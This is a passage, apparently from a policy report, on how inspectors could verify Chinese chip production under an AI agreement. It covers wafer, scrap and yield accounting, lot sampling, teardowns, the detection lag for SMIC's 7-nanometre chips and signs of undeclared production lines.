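A dishonest operator would therefore record the 200 wafers as scrap, raising the scrap figure from 800 to 1,000. Outsiders don't know SMIC's normal scrap rate, so they would have no reason to find 5% more suspicious than 4%.

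The factory would therefore have to keep scrapped wafers, as well as rejected dies, for inspectors to count. Inspectors could check whole wafers by serial number and broken ones by weight. A batch of 800 wafers weighs only about 100 kilograms. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, defective finished chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. The same rules could apply to this scrap.

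Test wafers could also hide undeclared production. Factories run many blank wafers through their machines to check for dirt or measure the thickness of a film, and they often polish and reuse them. If a factory bought 25,000 blanks and declared 20,000 starts, it might have used the other 5,000 for tests, or it might have printed chips on some of them. The inspectors' account should therefore include every wafer in the building, including those the factory says are only for tests.

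Yield is the hardest figure to check, because a die counts as "good" only if it passes a test that the producer designed. Inspectors would have to retest some wafers with a test programme that both sides had agreed. If SMIC declared a 50% yield as 30%, as in the earlier example, the average wafer would have about 72 good dies instead of 43, and retesting a few dozen wafers would expose the lie. Normal variation between wafers could easily hide an error of one percentage point. On this line, that error would amount to 28,600 dies a month, more than twice as many as the 200 missing wafers contain.

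### Comparing the account with the logs

A chip factory's software records when each carrier of wafers enters and leaves each machine, and the machines also keep their own logs. Inspectors could compare both records with the wafer account. Total machine use would reveal only large misstatements. If an advanced wafer needs about 100 lithography passes, a plant making 20,000 a month needs 2 million passes, which would keep at least ten machines busy. Another 200 wafers would add 20,000 passes, or about seven hours a month on each machine, and an operator could record those hours as maintenance.

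Checking individual lots is more promising. A lot is a group of wafers, typically one carrier's worth, that goes through the factory together. An unrecorded lot has to go through hundreds of steps on many kinds of machine, and at each step a supposedly idle machine will draw power and use chemicals. Baker suggests installing instruments on the machines or their power supplies and monitoring the factory's purchases of materials. To hide a lot, the factory would then have to falsify its logs to match both meters it did not control and its suppliers' invoices.

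North Korea's first nuclear declaration failed a cross-check of this kind. In May 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled equipment and waste at the Yongbyon site. Chemical separation removes the americium that forms as one type of plutonium decays, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented.

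The IAEA could therefore show that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence had pointed it to two sites that appeared to hold more waste, and it asked to visit them. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Silicon cannot be dated by radioactive decay, but dies can carry an identification number in their circuits. If inspectors bought a processor, read the number and traced the die to a lot that the factory had recorded as scrap, they would have equally clear evidence that the factory's account was false. Like the IAEA, though, they could not tell from one such die how many others there were.

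### How many lots to check

If a fraction $f$ of the lots have false records and inspectors check $n$ lots at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5% of the lots are misreported, a sample of 59 lots gives inspectors a 95% chance of detecting at least one misreported lot. Baker rearranges the same rule to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine in data centres.

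| Share of lots misreported | Lots to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The factory in the example starts only 800 lots a month, so inspectors would have to check about a third of them to catch a 1% fraud within the month. The number is closer to 250 than 299 because they would not check the same lot twice. But the chance of detection grows if the fraud continues. If inspectors check 59 lots a month, they have a 45% chance of catching a 1% fraud in the first month and about a 95% chance of catching it within five. By then the factory would have diverted 1,000 wafers, with about 54,000 good dies.

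The formula assumes that the inspectors choose at random and that the factory can't correct its records once it knows their choice. The IAEA meets the second condition with "mailbox declarations", which an operator submits before it learns what the inspectors will check.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise only half, checking 59 lots gives them a 78% chance, rather than 95%, of finding at least one. They would need to check 119 lots to get back to 95%.

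Finally, the false lots must be on the list from which the inspectors choose, because a lot with no record will never come up in a sample of records. Inspectors therefore need to pick carriers on the factory floor and look for their records, as well as picking records and looking for the wafers.

### Dies for teardown

Inspectors should send some of the sampled dies to a laboratory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that teardowns can reveal performance characteristics of a chip, and suggests using them to check whether chips are improving in forbidden ways. The laboratory would check each die's size, design and manufacturing process against the production declaration. This would expose a factory that recorded AI dies as phone dies, for instance, or N+3 wafers as N+2.

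Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about this method in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Nobody can image all the layers of an advanced chip without destroying it, and there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Even if dozens of sampled chips are clean, another chip could therefore contain a hidden circuit. This is a serious problem for an agreement that relies on the chips to monitor themselves, since a single modified chip might be enough to defeat it. It matters much less for counting, because a producer that wants to hide thousands of AI dies has to mislabel them, and a random sample can detect mislabeling on that scale.

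### Counting at the exit

The closest precedent for monitoring a factory's exit is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles and went on making a permitted one that looked similar from outside. American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Utah. The treaty allowed this for up to 13 years. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, but they could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, they could also require the opening of up to eight missile canisters a year.

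Unlike missile inspectors, who could ignore cars and pedestrians, chip inspectors would need to scan bags and parcels as well as vehicles, because someone could carry a box of wafers out in a rucksack. Once cut, the 10,900 good dies in the example would weigh less than eight kilograms. Whole wafers are 30 centimetres across and break easily, and clean rooms have few doors, which would make smuggling harder. Wafers that leave officially could travel in sealed boxes, and inspectors at the packaging plant would open the boxes and count the wafers.

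Testing a plant's declared figures takes more than occasional visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of chip factories, as possible today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. The IAEA covers the gaps between its nuclear inspections with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. How much inspectors use such equipment may depend on who they work for. In a dataset of treaties compiled by AMC Insights (2026), international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. A purely American-Chinese arrangement would therefore have fewer precedents for remote monitoring.

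### What the AI proposals specify

Proposals for AI agreements often call for factory monitoring without explaining how to do the accounting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Six include some form of chip production tracking, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Neither of the two proposals that would cap production includes these inspections, and it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a cap without going into the factories.

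*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the three proposals. The table compares it with the other main proposals.

| Proposal | At the factory | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Instruments on machines, purchase monitoring, exit monitoring, searches for secret rooms and undeclared machines | How to account for scrap and yield |
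| Wasil and colleagues | A ceiling on output from floor area or the number of lithography machines; samples of chips, possibly partway through production | How to get from the ceiling to actual output |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, to check capacity and look for unauthorised production | The details of production tracking, which they leave to future work |
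| Harack and colleagues | Checks on chip factories as one of the supply chain's choke points | Most of the method; they refer readers to other work on the supply chain |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VI | Monitoring of memory and logic production, testing, packaging and assembly | The monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip, which they leave to an unwritten annex |

Baker gives the most detailed list of methods for a factory, though as an illustration of what is possible, not a recommendation. Because a state might pretend to destroy finished chips, he also proposes that inspectors watch the destruction. None of the five sources explains how to check a yield.

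The ceiling that Wasil and colleagues suggest would be of little use for checking SMIC's figures. China has bought so many lithography machines that the ceiling could reveal only a very large overstatement, and it would not reveal an understatement.

Scher and Thiergart rate factory inspection as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. That seems right for sending people and cameras into a building, but the wafer account needs agreed definitions, reading equipment and several months of records before the first comparison is useful. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that inspections could check either that a factory stays below a maximum number of chips or that it makes only authorised designs. The second is much easier to check, because a few samples can show which designs a factory makes but not how many chips it produces.

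Article VI requires a factory to stop making AI chips if monitoring is not feasible or not yet set up, until monitoring is in place. This gives a producer a strong reason to cooperate, but it depends on the government being willing to close its most advanced lines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a similar halt would be feasible because so few companies are involved, and they name TSMC, the Dutch lithography company ASML and the three big memory makers. However, China's domestic supply chain exists largely to avoid depending on those companies.

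### Protecting process secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to verify production may also see how the factory works. Harack and colleagues think human inspectors could walk through a data centre without learning much of value, but they see chip factories as different. Leading producers owe part of their advantage to trade secrets, and their governments would treat a leak as an economic and perhaps a military threat. The researchers expect "intense pushback" unless someone develops a way to verify production without exposing those secrets. They have TSMC and Nvidia in mind, but SMIC has as much reason to worry. It has learned to make 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines, and its rivals would like to know how well it does so.

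The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a procedure for this called managed access. During a challenge inspection, which another member state can request at short notice, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure has little practical record.

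A chip factory could cover its machines' screens and leave the wafer carriers visible, since inspectors can count the wafers passing through an etching machine without seeing its settings. But covers can also hide undeclared machines, so inspectors would need to look under a few of them, chosen at random, and check the floor plan for rooms the factory had not mentioned.

Another answer is to restrict what the instruments measure. An electronic reader at a doorway could record only serial numbers. For the logs, the factory could use a cryptographic commitment, which Harack and colleagues discuss for data about AI models. At the end of each month, the factory would compute a short code from its complete records and give inspectors only the code. Any later change to the records would produce a different code. With a suitable scheme, the factory could then reveal only the entries for the 59 chosen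 lots and prove that it had not altered them.

Both sides have to trust the instruments, but the host will suspect that a foreign device is being used to spy, and the inspectors will suspect that a local one gives false readings. Designing the instruments jointly helps but takes time. According to Harack and colleagues, work on the INF Treaty's verification equipment began years before the signing. Even so, in March 1990, the Soviet side moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without an x-ray because the two governments were still arguing over how to use the new x-ray machine.

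Anyone who buys a Huawei phone can already measure SMIC's transistors and wiring, as Ahmad and Wagner did for N+3, so teardown samples reveal little new about them. The most sensitive figure that inspectors need is the yield, because rivals and foreign governments could use it to judge how well the process works. Covers and restricted instruments can protect the recipe, but the yield has to be in the declaration, so it can be protected only by limiting who may read it.

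### China's record under inspection

China has accepted foreign inspectors before, usually with a narrow remit. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it has no duty to open its civilian nuclear plants, but since 1989 it has offered the IAEA a list of facilities the agency may choose to inspect. The agency has inspected a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi that uses Russian centrifuges, after China, Russia and the IAEA worked out a method that protected the design. This is an encouraging precedent for inspecting sensitive machinery, but it offers little help in checking whether China has declared every plant, because China decides which facilities go on the list.

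China has also received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, including many at commercial chemical plants. Even so, the US State Department has said in recent years that it cannot certify China's compliance, because of concerns about research on toxins and drug-based agents. Routine visits to declared plants have not settled that dispute, which is about work done elsewhere.

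Access to company records is a closer parallel. For more than a decade, China prevented American regulators from inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law threatening to remove those companies from US stock exchanges. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and that December the American audit regulator said it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its inspectors worked in Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed.

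In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government kept delaying its visits to check on exported technology, the companies concerned could end up on the Entity List. China's commerce ministry then became more cooperative, and by the end of the year the department had completed enough checks to remove about 25 Chinese organisations from its list of companies it could not verify.

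SMIC once agreed to such visits. In 2007 the Commerce Department included SMIC and a Hua Hong company among the first five firms in China allowed to receive certain American goods without individual licences. In return, they had to allow on-site reviews by US officials. The reviews concerned how the companies used the goods, not how many wafers they made, and SMIC was then far from the leading edge. SMIC also had an incentive to let the officials in, which an agreement that offered only inspections would not provide.

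## The Kirin 9000S and how late outsiders learned of Chinese progress

Inspectors can test the figures for a declared plant, but they would need another way to learn that an undeclared one exists, such as buying chips and taking them apart. Analysts outside China have identified all three of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class processes this way, without declarations or access to the factories, so the dates give a rough idea of how long Chinese production can go unnoticed.

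Detection lag is the time from first production to public proof that names the manufacturer. Production starts when wafers for a commercial product enter the production line, so laboratory samples don't count. The proof has to be public because other parties to an agreement can't evaluate a secret finding.

Intelligence services may learn of progress much earlier than the public. After August 2021 the US government typically denied nearly all export licences for SMIC's most advanced plants, according to industry sources cited in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This was 11 months before anyone published evidence of a 7-nanometre-class chip from SMIC. Officials may have known what SMIC was making, or they may have become stricter with a company on the Entity List.

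### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. The phone's specifications mentioned satellite calls but gave no information on how powerful the processor was, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023).

The Kirin 9000S processor could easily have been old stock. Its markings resembled those on the Kirin 9000 chips in Huawei's 2020 and 2021 phones, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s Hi36A0 GFCV120 SMIC 7 nm N+2 FinFET Process*. TSMC made the earlier chips on its 5-nanometre process. The two dies were also almost the same size, at 107 and 105 square millimetres.

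TechInsights, which says it analysed the phone within 24 hours, settled the question by measuring the chip. Features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The smallest structures were finer than in SMIC's 14-nanometre process but coarser than in a 5-nanometre one, which ruled out a leftover Kirin 9000. The spacing of the gates, fins and lowest wiring matched a 7-nanometre process. TechInsights shared its report with Reuters on 4 September, six days after the launch.

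US officials were more cautious. On 5 September National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said he would withhold comment on the chip until the government had "more information about precisely its character and composition", the South China Morning Post reported. The Commerce Department called it a "purported 7nm chip", according to WTTL's *All Eyes on Phones*.

Two weeks later, on 19 September, Raimondo appeared before the House Science Committee. She told Representative Darrell Issa that the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the U.S. House transcript. Her statement left open whether SMIC could make the chip in volume.

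At a Senate hearing on 4 October, Raimondo called the reports of the chip "incredibly disturbing" (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*). Two days later, McCaul and Gallagher (2023), the Republican chairmen of two House committees, wrote to Sullivan. They misquoted her as saying "deeply disturbing" and asked for a classified briefing on the intelligence that had changed her opinion. Her remark is compatible with her earlier statement, since a chip can be disturbing before anyone knows how many exist. But the public could not tell whether she had seen new evidence between the two.

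### What "at scale" would have taken

Outsiders could examine the chip but still disagreed about how well SMIC could make it. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, reported that some commentators put the yield at only 10%, while their sources in China suggested about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. That implies a yield of 86% for a die of this size under the simple yield formula. They also argued that the structures in TechInsights' images looked too clean for a poor process, and that the phones varied little in performance. They admitted that none of this was "bullet proof".

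Sales plans offer a better test. CSIS reported that Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chips. A wafer holds about 596 dies of 107 square millimetres, so the two yields imply very different production:

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers for 20 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 336,000 |
| 86% | 513 | 39,000 |

At a 10% yield, a plant running 50,000 wafers a month would have needed almost seven months to make the chips for 20 million phones. That capacity was the most optimistic rumour Patel and colleagues had heard for SMIC's first 7-nanometre plant, and they did not expect the plant to have all its lithography machines until mid-2024. The yield and the phone figure could therefore hardly both have been right. Raimondo could have learned more about the scale of production from sales figures than from another teardown.

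### The Bitcoin miner

CNN (2023) reported that the phone shocked industry experts. SMIC had, however, announced its 7-nanometre process more than three years earlier, in early 2020, according to Hutcheson's *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*. Hutcheson, an executive at TechInsights, admits that he was among the many who did not think the process commercially feasible.

That December, Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, wrote that risk production would begin in April 2021, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. Risk production is trial manufacturing before large-volume production. The chairman's letter in SMIC's *Annual Report 2020*, dated 31 March 2021, said that the company's second generation of FinFET technology had already entered risk production, without calling it 7 nanometres. In July 2021, Caixin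 Global's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland’s Leading Chipmaker* reported that SMIC was spending heavily on mass production at 7 nanometres.

MinerVa says its Bitcoin-mining chip went into production that same month. It described the chip on its website on 22 September 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. TechInsights bought one on the open market, and its findings became public in July 2022. The lag was about a year if MinerVa's production date is correct, or ten months counting from the web page. Anyone could have bought the chip during those ten months.

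In *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, TechInsights wrote cautiously that SMIC "appears to have used" 7-nanometre technology and that the chip might lead to a "true" process that also included dense memory. A follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, removed the doubt about the transistor size.

The discovery changed few minds about what SMIC could make because mining chips are so easy to produce. CSIS points out that they don't need the dense on-chip memory of a phone processor. This one is also tiny, at 19.3 square millimetres. By the same yield formula, if nine in ten Kirin 9000S dies from a production line failed, about two-thirds of the mining chips from that line would still work.

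The volume could have been tiny too. Each mining machine contains 360 chips, and a wafer holds about 3,500, so 100 wafers at a two-thirds yield would have supplied more than 600 machines. In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, a set of answers from TechInsights to questions about the chip, Abt expected SMIC's capacity to be "very limited". That was a reasonable guess from the evidence, but 13 months later Huawei was selling a phone that needed a much better process.

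The United States introduced its countrywide controls in October 2022, three months after the MinerVa finding. According to CSIS, the controls were meant to push Chinese chipmaking back to a level less advanced than 14 nanometres. By then SMIC had already bought most of the equipment it needed and mainly had to learn to use it better. The public evidence came too late for export controls to stop those purchases.

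### A false alarm and a third process

In December 2023 Huawei began selling the Qingyun L540 laptop with a 5-nanometre processor, the Kirin 9006C. Some observers concluded that SMIC had advanced another generation, because the laptop came so soon after the Mate 60 Pro. About a month later, in January 2024, TechInsights opened the laptop for Bloomberg and found that TSMC had made the chip. The package dated from around the third quarter of 2020, when Huawei was losing access to TSMC.

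A similar expectation arose in 2025, when Huawei released a folding laptop with the Kirin X90. But TechInsights found that SMIC had made that chip with N+2, the same process it had used for the Kirin 9000S. Both errors exaggerated Chinese progress. If a declaration had been in force, the L540 could have led to a false accusation that China was hiding a 5-nanometre line.

The Kirin 9030 went on sale in the Mate 80 series in November 2025, and TechInsights identified SMIC's N+3 process in December. Ahmad and Wagner published their detailed measurements in June 2026. This time outsiders had anticipated the process. In 2023 Patel and colleagues correctly predicted an N+3 chip in 2025 or 2026, but they expected more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner measured.

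Nobody has published when SMIC started the first commercial wafers for either Kirin chip. The table below allows three months in the wafer factory and one month for packaging and phone assembly. The true lags are probably longer, because Huawei would have built up stock before each launch.

| Chip | First production | On sale | Public proof of the maker | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa miner, SMIC N+1 | July 2021, by MinerVa's account | Advertised by September 2021 | July 2022 | About 12 months |
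| Kirin 9000S, SMIC N+2 | Late April 2023 or earlier | 29 August 2023 | 4 September 2023 | At least 4 months |
| Kirin 9006C, TSMC | 2020 or earlier | December 2023 | January 2024 | Not applicable |
| Kirin 9030, SMIC N+3 | Late July 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | December 2025 | At least 4 months |

Date codes in the phones don't narrow these estimates. Ahmad and Wagner found that some Mate 80 phones contain CXMT memory packaged in week 45 of 2025, in early November, but SMIC could have made the phones' processors months earlier.

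### What a teardown can show

A laboratory can usually establish who made a chip, which process they used and how densely they packed the transistors. It identifies the maker by comparing the die's markings, layout and dimensions with those of known chips. This takes some judgement when one company's process resembles another's. SemiAnalysis reported that TechInsights' first images of the MinerVa chip suggested a close copy of TSMC's 7-nanometre technology.

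The fin dimensions are also approximate, according to Ahmad and Wagner, because they come from "a handful of cuts" through the chip. Those cuts are enough to distinguish N+3 from N+2, but they provide little evidence of how consistently SMIC can make the same structure across thousands of wafers.

Abt writes that the specific tools used to make a chip cannot be identified from its structures. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double from quadruple patterning but did not try to infer the wavelength of light used for any layer. A teardown might therefore miss it if China began using an EUV machine of its own on a few layers.

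A teardown also can't reliably identify the factory. Two SMIC plants running N+2 should produce nearly identical dies, and Hua Hong, which is licensing the process, might too. Without factory records, a laboratory would need samples known to come from each plant and some consistent difference between them.

Examining a chip cannot reveal production volume. One working processor could come from a line that starts 500 wafers a month or 50,000. The chip also offers only indirect signs of yield, such as uneven wires or cores that the maker has switched off. Analysts looking at the same Kirin 9000S could therefore agree on the manufacturing process and still disagree about whether one die in ten worked or nearly nine in ten.

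Teardowns depend on getting a sample. Consumer phones are easy to buy, and TechInsights identified the Kirin 9030 even after China had barred its own organisations from dealing with the company. Data-centre chips are harder to obtain, because cloud companies receive them in servers under contract and have no reason to resell them. TechInsights eventually took apart several Ascend 910Cs, but a chip that SMIC made only for the armed forces might never reach a laboratory.

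### Did detection fail?

There is good reason to think outsiders learned of Chinese progress late. SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips were apparently on sale for most of a year before anyone published proof, and US officials still lacked evidence about production volume after the Mate 60 Pro appeared. Under an agreement, a similar delay could let substantial undeclared production go undetected. The hypothetical undeclared Plant C could make enough dies for 540,000 AI processors in a year, or 180,000 in four months.

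The opposite reading is that a product can't stay hidden once it is for sale. TechInsights needed six days to analyze the Kirin 9000S, and the delay was longer for the MinerVa chip because of a lack of interest. SMIC had already announced the process, newspapers had covered it, and the customer had advertised the chip. A verification agency that bought every new Chinese processor as soon as it appeared could probably have cut that year-long delay to a few months.

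The evidence favours this second view for consumer products, but only on whether a process exists. If China had declared at the end of 2021 that it made no 7-nanometre-class chips, the MinerVa teardown would have proved the declaration false. The same teardown would not have revealed a false declaration of 500 wafers a month when China was making 5,000.

Commercial teardowns would therefore work best alongside a declared list of products. China would name every advanced chip its factories make and supply a reference sample of each. Any chip bought on the market that matched none of the samples would be evidence that the list was incomplete. The samples would also help laboratories avoid another mistake like the one over the L540. A state that wanted to cheat would then do better to make extra copies of a declared chip at an undeclared plant, because they would look the same under a microscope.

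## What an undeclared production line could look like

A state could make undeclared copies of a declared chip in several ways, each of which would leave different signs. It could use a hidden site, a known plant that runs under another owner's name, an advanced line inside a plant declared as mature (one that makes older, simpler chips), or a pilot line that produces in volume. It could also make more chips on a declared line than it reported.

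| Undeclared line | Construction | Power, gas and water | Equipment orders | Staff | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | A large new building or refit | Heavy supply where there was none | A full set of machines | Hundreds of engineers in a new place | More chips in use than declared plants could make |
| Known plant, other owner's name | Visible and already mapped | Normal for a chip factory | More or better machines than the owner's business needs | Managers and engineers from the real operator | Chips for a customer the owner does not name |
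| Advanced work in a mature plant | Little or none | A small rise | Machines too precise for the declared products | New hires with 7-nanometre experience | Fewer mature chips than before |
| Pilot line in volume | A very large research building | Steady use, day and night | Several copies of the same machine | Operators as well as researchers | Many copies of one design |
| Extra output on a declared line | None | A small rise | More blank wafers and chemicals | Overtime | More chips than the plant declared |

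The last column is less useful than it seems because nobody knows how many AI chips are in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a company and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Plant C, the undeclared factory in the earlier example, could add 540,000 processors in a year without noticeably conflicting with these figures.

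### A hidden factory

Plant C starts 2,500 wafers a month. TSMC averages roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and eight cubic metres of water for each wafer it ships. At those rates, Plant C would draw about 7 megawatts around the clock and use 20,000 cubic metres of water a month.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection for data centres at about 10 megawatts, because smaller ones have the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. A 7-megawatt chip factory would be easier to recognise than a data centre of that size, because it needs gas tanks, a water purification plant, exhaust scrubbers and a large clean room. But an analyst would first have to find the building among China's many industrial estates.

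Koopmanschap and Barten argue that factories capable of producing frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for some years. Their broader case for monitoring production and their case for a halt both rely on the dominance of ASML's EUV machines, TSMC and the three big HBM makers.

Most of this does not apply to the Chinese supply chain. SMIC has made 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV machines since 2021, and SJ Semiconductor can package them without TSMC. The point about HBM is more applicable, since CXMT was still sending out samples in October 2026, but Huawei's 950PR probably doesn't need HBM.

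Much also depends on how "frontier" is defined. A hidden Chinese factory could not make a chip equal to Nvidia's newest, but an agreement that adds up computing power would still have to count a large number of weaker chips. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss thresholds based on such totals, but they leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty with a Chinese declaration.

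Their argument from size and complexity still holds. Even without EUV, a separate 7-nanometre-class factory would take years to build and cost billions of dollars. It would also need specialised equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips. For lithography, this would mean accounting for almost every machine already in China. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024. Chinese buyers took roughly 90 that year, and Plant C would need two at the theoretical maximum speed, or perhaps three in practice.

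ASML could say how many machines it sold and where it installed them, but it would have no records of Chinese-made ones. In July 2026, The Information's exclusive report *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* said that such machines were in mass production. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) describes the reported machine as an immersion system. *Esta es la empresa china que ya tiene la codiciada máquina* (2026), from the Chilean news site TransMedia, instead calls the production small-scale and names Huawei as the first customer.

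It is too early to conclude that China can equip a 7-nanometre-class line with its own lithography machines. In March, heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* put Chinese lithography at about the 28-nanometre generation. Multipatterning could let such a machine print finer features, but only if the machine aligned successive exposures accurately enough. According to heise, the most accurate machine ASML is allowed to sell to China aligns them to within 1.5 nanometres. If Chinese machines come close to that, foreign toolmakers' sales records will become steadily less reliable for estimating how many lines China could equip.

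### The Huawei-linked plants

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, first alleged that Huawei was running a secret network of chip factories, and named five plants. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, they belonged to Pengxinwei, Pensun (formerly Pengxinxu), SwaySure, Si'En in Qingdao and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua. Tom's Hardware judged the plants suitable only for commodity chips. Si'En, for example, made microcontrollers and power electronics on processes from 28 to 180 nanometres.

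By May 2025 the alleged network had grown to at least 11 plants, a figure that Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, take from South Korean media citing unnamed industry sources. The breakdown is hard to follow. It gives Si'En five plants and Pengxinwei and Pensun two each, and a satellite analysis gives SwaySure three more, for a total of 12 before counting any for the three other companies on the list. At least five of the plants are supposedly capable of processes below 7 nanometres, which would put a maker of chips for household devices and a DRAM company level with or ahead of SMIC.

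The best physical evidence comes from Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, where the Financial Times used satellite images and visits by reporters to identify three factories built since 2022. They share a distinctive style, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The newspaper's sources said that Huawei ran one of them itself and that SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking equipment, and SwaySure ran the others. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports that Huawei's plant was already making 7-nanometre chips. Even with the satellite images, outsiders disagreed about who ran which plant. Sources cited by Tsai and Li thought that the one identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's.

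Huawei denies links with SiCarrier and SwaySure, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*, though industry experts say it supports them with investment, staff and technology. A city investment fund formally owns the Shenzhen chipmakers. Huawei could therefore decide what they make without owning them.

The US government partly agrees with the experts. In *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security listed Pensun, Si'En, SwaySure and SiCarrier because it judged that they pose "a significant risk of contributing" to Huawei's efforts to help China make its own advanced chips. To add a company, a committee of officials needs a majority vote and reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses such a risk. The bureau published no evidence that any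 of the four was making advanced chips.

| Claim | Public basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Three large plants appeared in Guanlan after 2022 | Satellite images and visits | Strong |
| Huawei supports or directs several of the companies | US listings, a trade group, many unnamed insiders; Huawei denies some of the links | Fairly strong |
| Huawei itself makes 7-nanometre chips in Guanlan | Unnamed sources, with a dispute over which company runs the plant | Weak |
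| The network has 11 plants | Unnamed sources and an inconsistent count | Weak |
| Five plants can go below 7 nanometres | The same sources | Very weak |

Some of these claims look better supported than they are because they have been repeated. TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel and Nvidia in the dust* repeated the figure of 11 in 2026, alongside a claim that Huawei and SwaySure were jointly building memory factories, and noted Huawei's denial. tbreak traced details of the alleged joint plant, including a capacity of 140,000 wafers a month, to one X account.

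Equipment spending is better evidence that the network is large. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimate that the network went from buying almost no foreign chipmaking machines in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer in 2024. They were arguing for tighter controls, and the estimate depends on which companies they count as Huawei's. Still, a buyer of that size is hard to miss in the toolmakers' sales. Those sales don't show where each machine ended up. In 2025 Washington listed two companies for acquiring American equipment for SMIC's plants (Reuters, *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East*, 2025), so the buyer named on an order may not be the user.

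Ownership matters less for a production declaration than for export controls, where it is crucial because a licence depends on who receives the goods. In a declaration, the Chinese government would have to list every advanced line, whoever owned it. If it listed the Guanlan plants correctly, inspectors could count their wafers without settling whether Huawei owned the plants. If it left them out, inspectors could use the satellite images to locate the site and ask about it.

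### SMIC's wafer bridge

The boundary between two plants can also be unclear when one company owns both. SMIC has two factories joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. Patel and colleagues write that the two buildings work as one continuous clean room. In October 2024, however, US rules treated them as separate. One was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other could import much of the same equipment because it officially ran only older processes.

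The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in its *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) that officials could refuse to license a machine for SMIC South, SMIC's most advanced line, but license the same machine for the building next door. In December 2024, the Commerce Department tightened its licensing policy for several SMIC companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP objected that the new rules still left a loophole for plants joined by bridges or tunnels.

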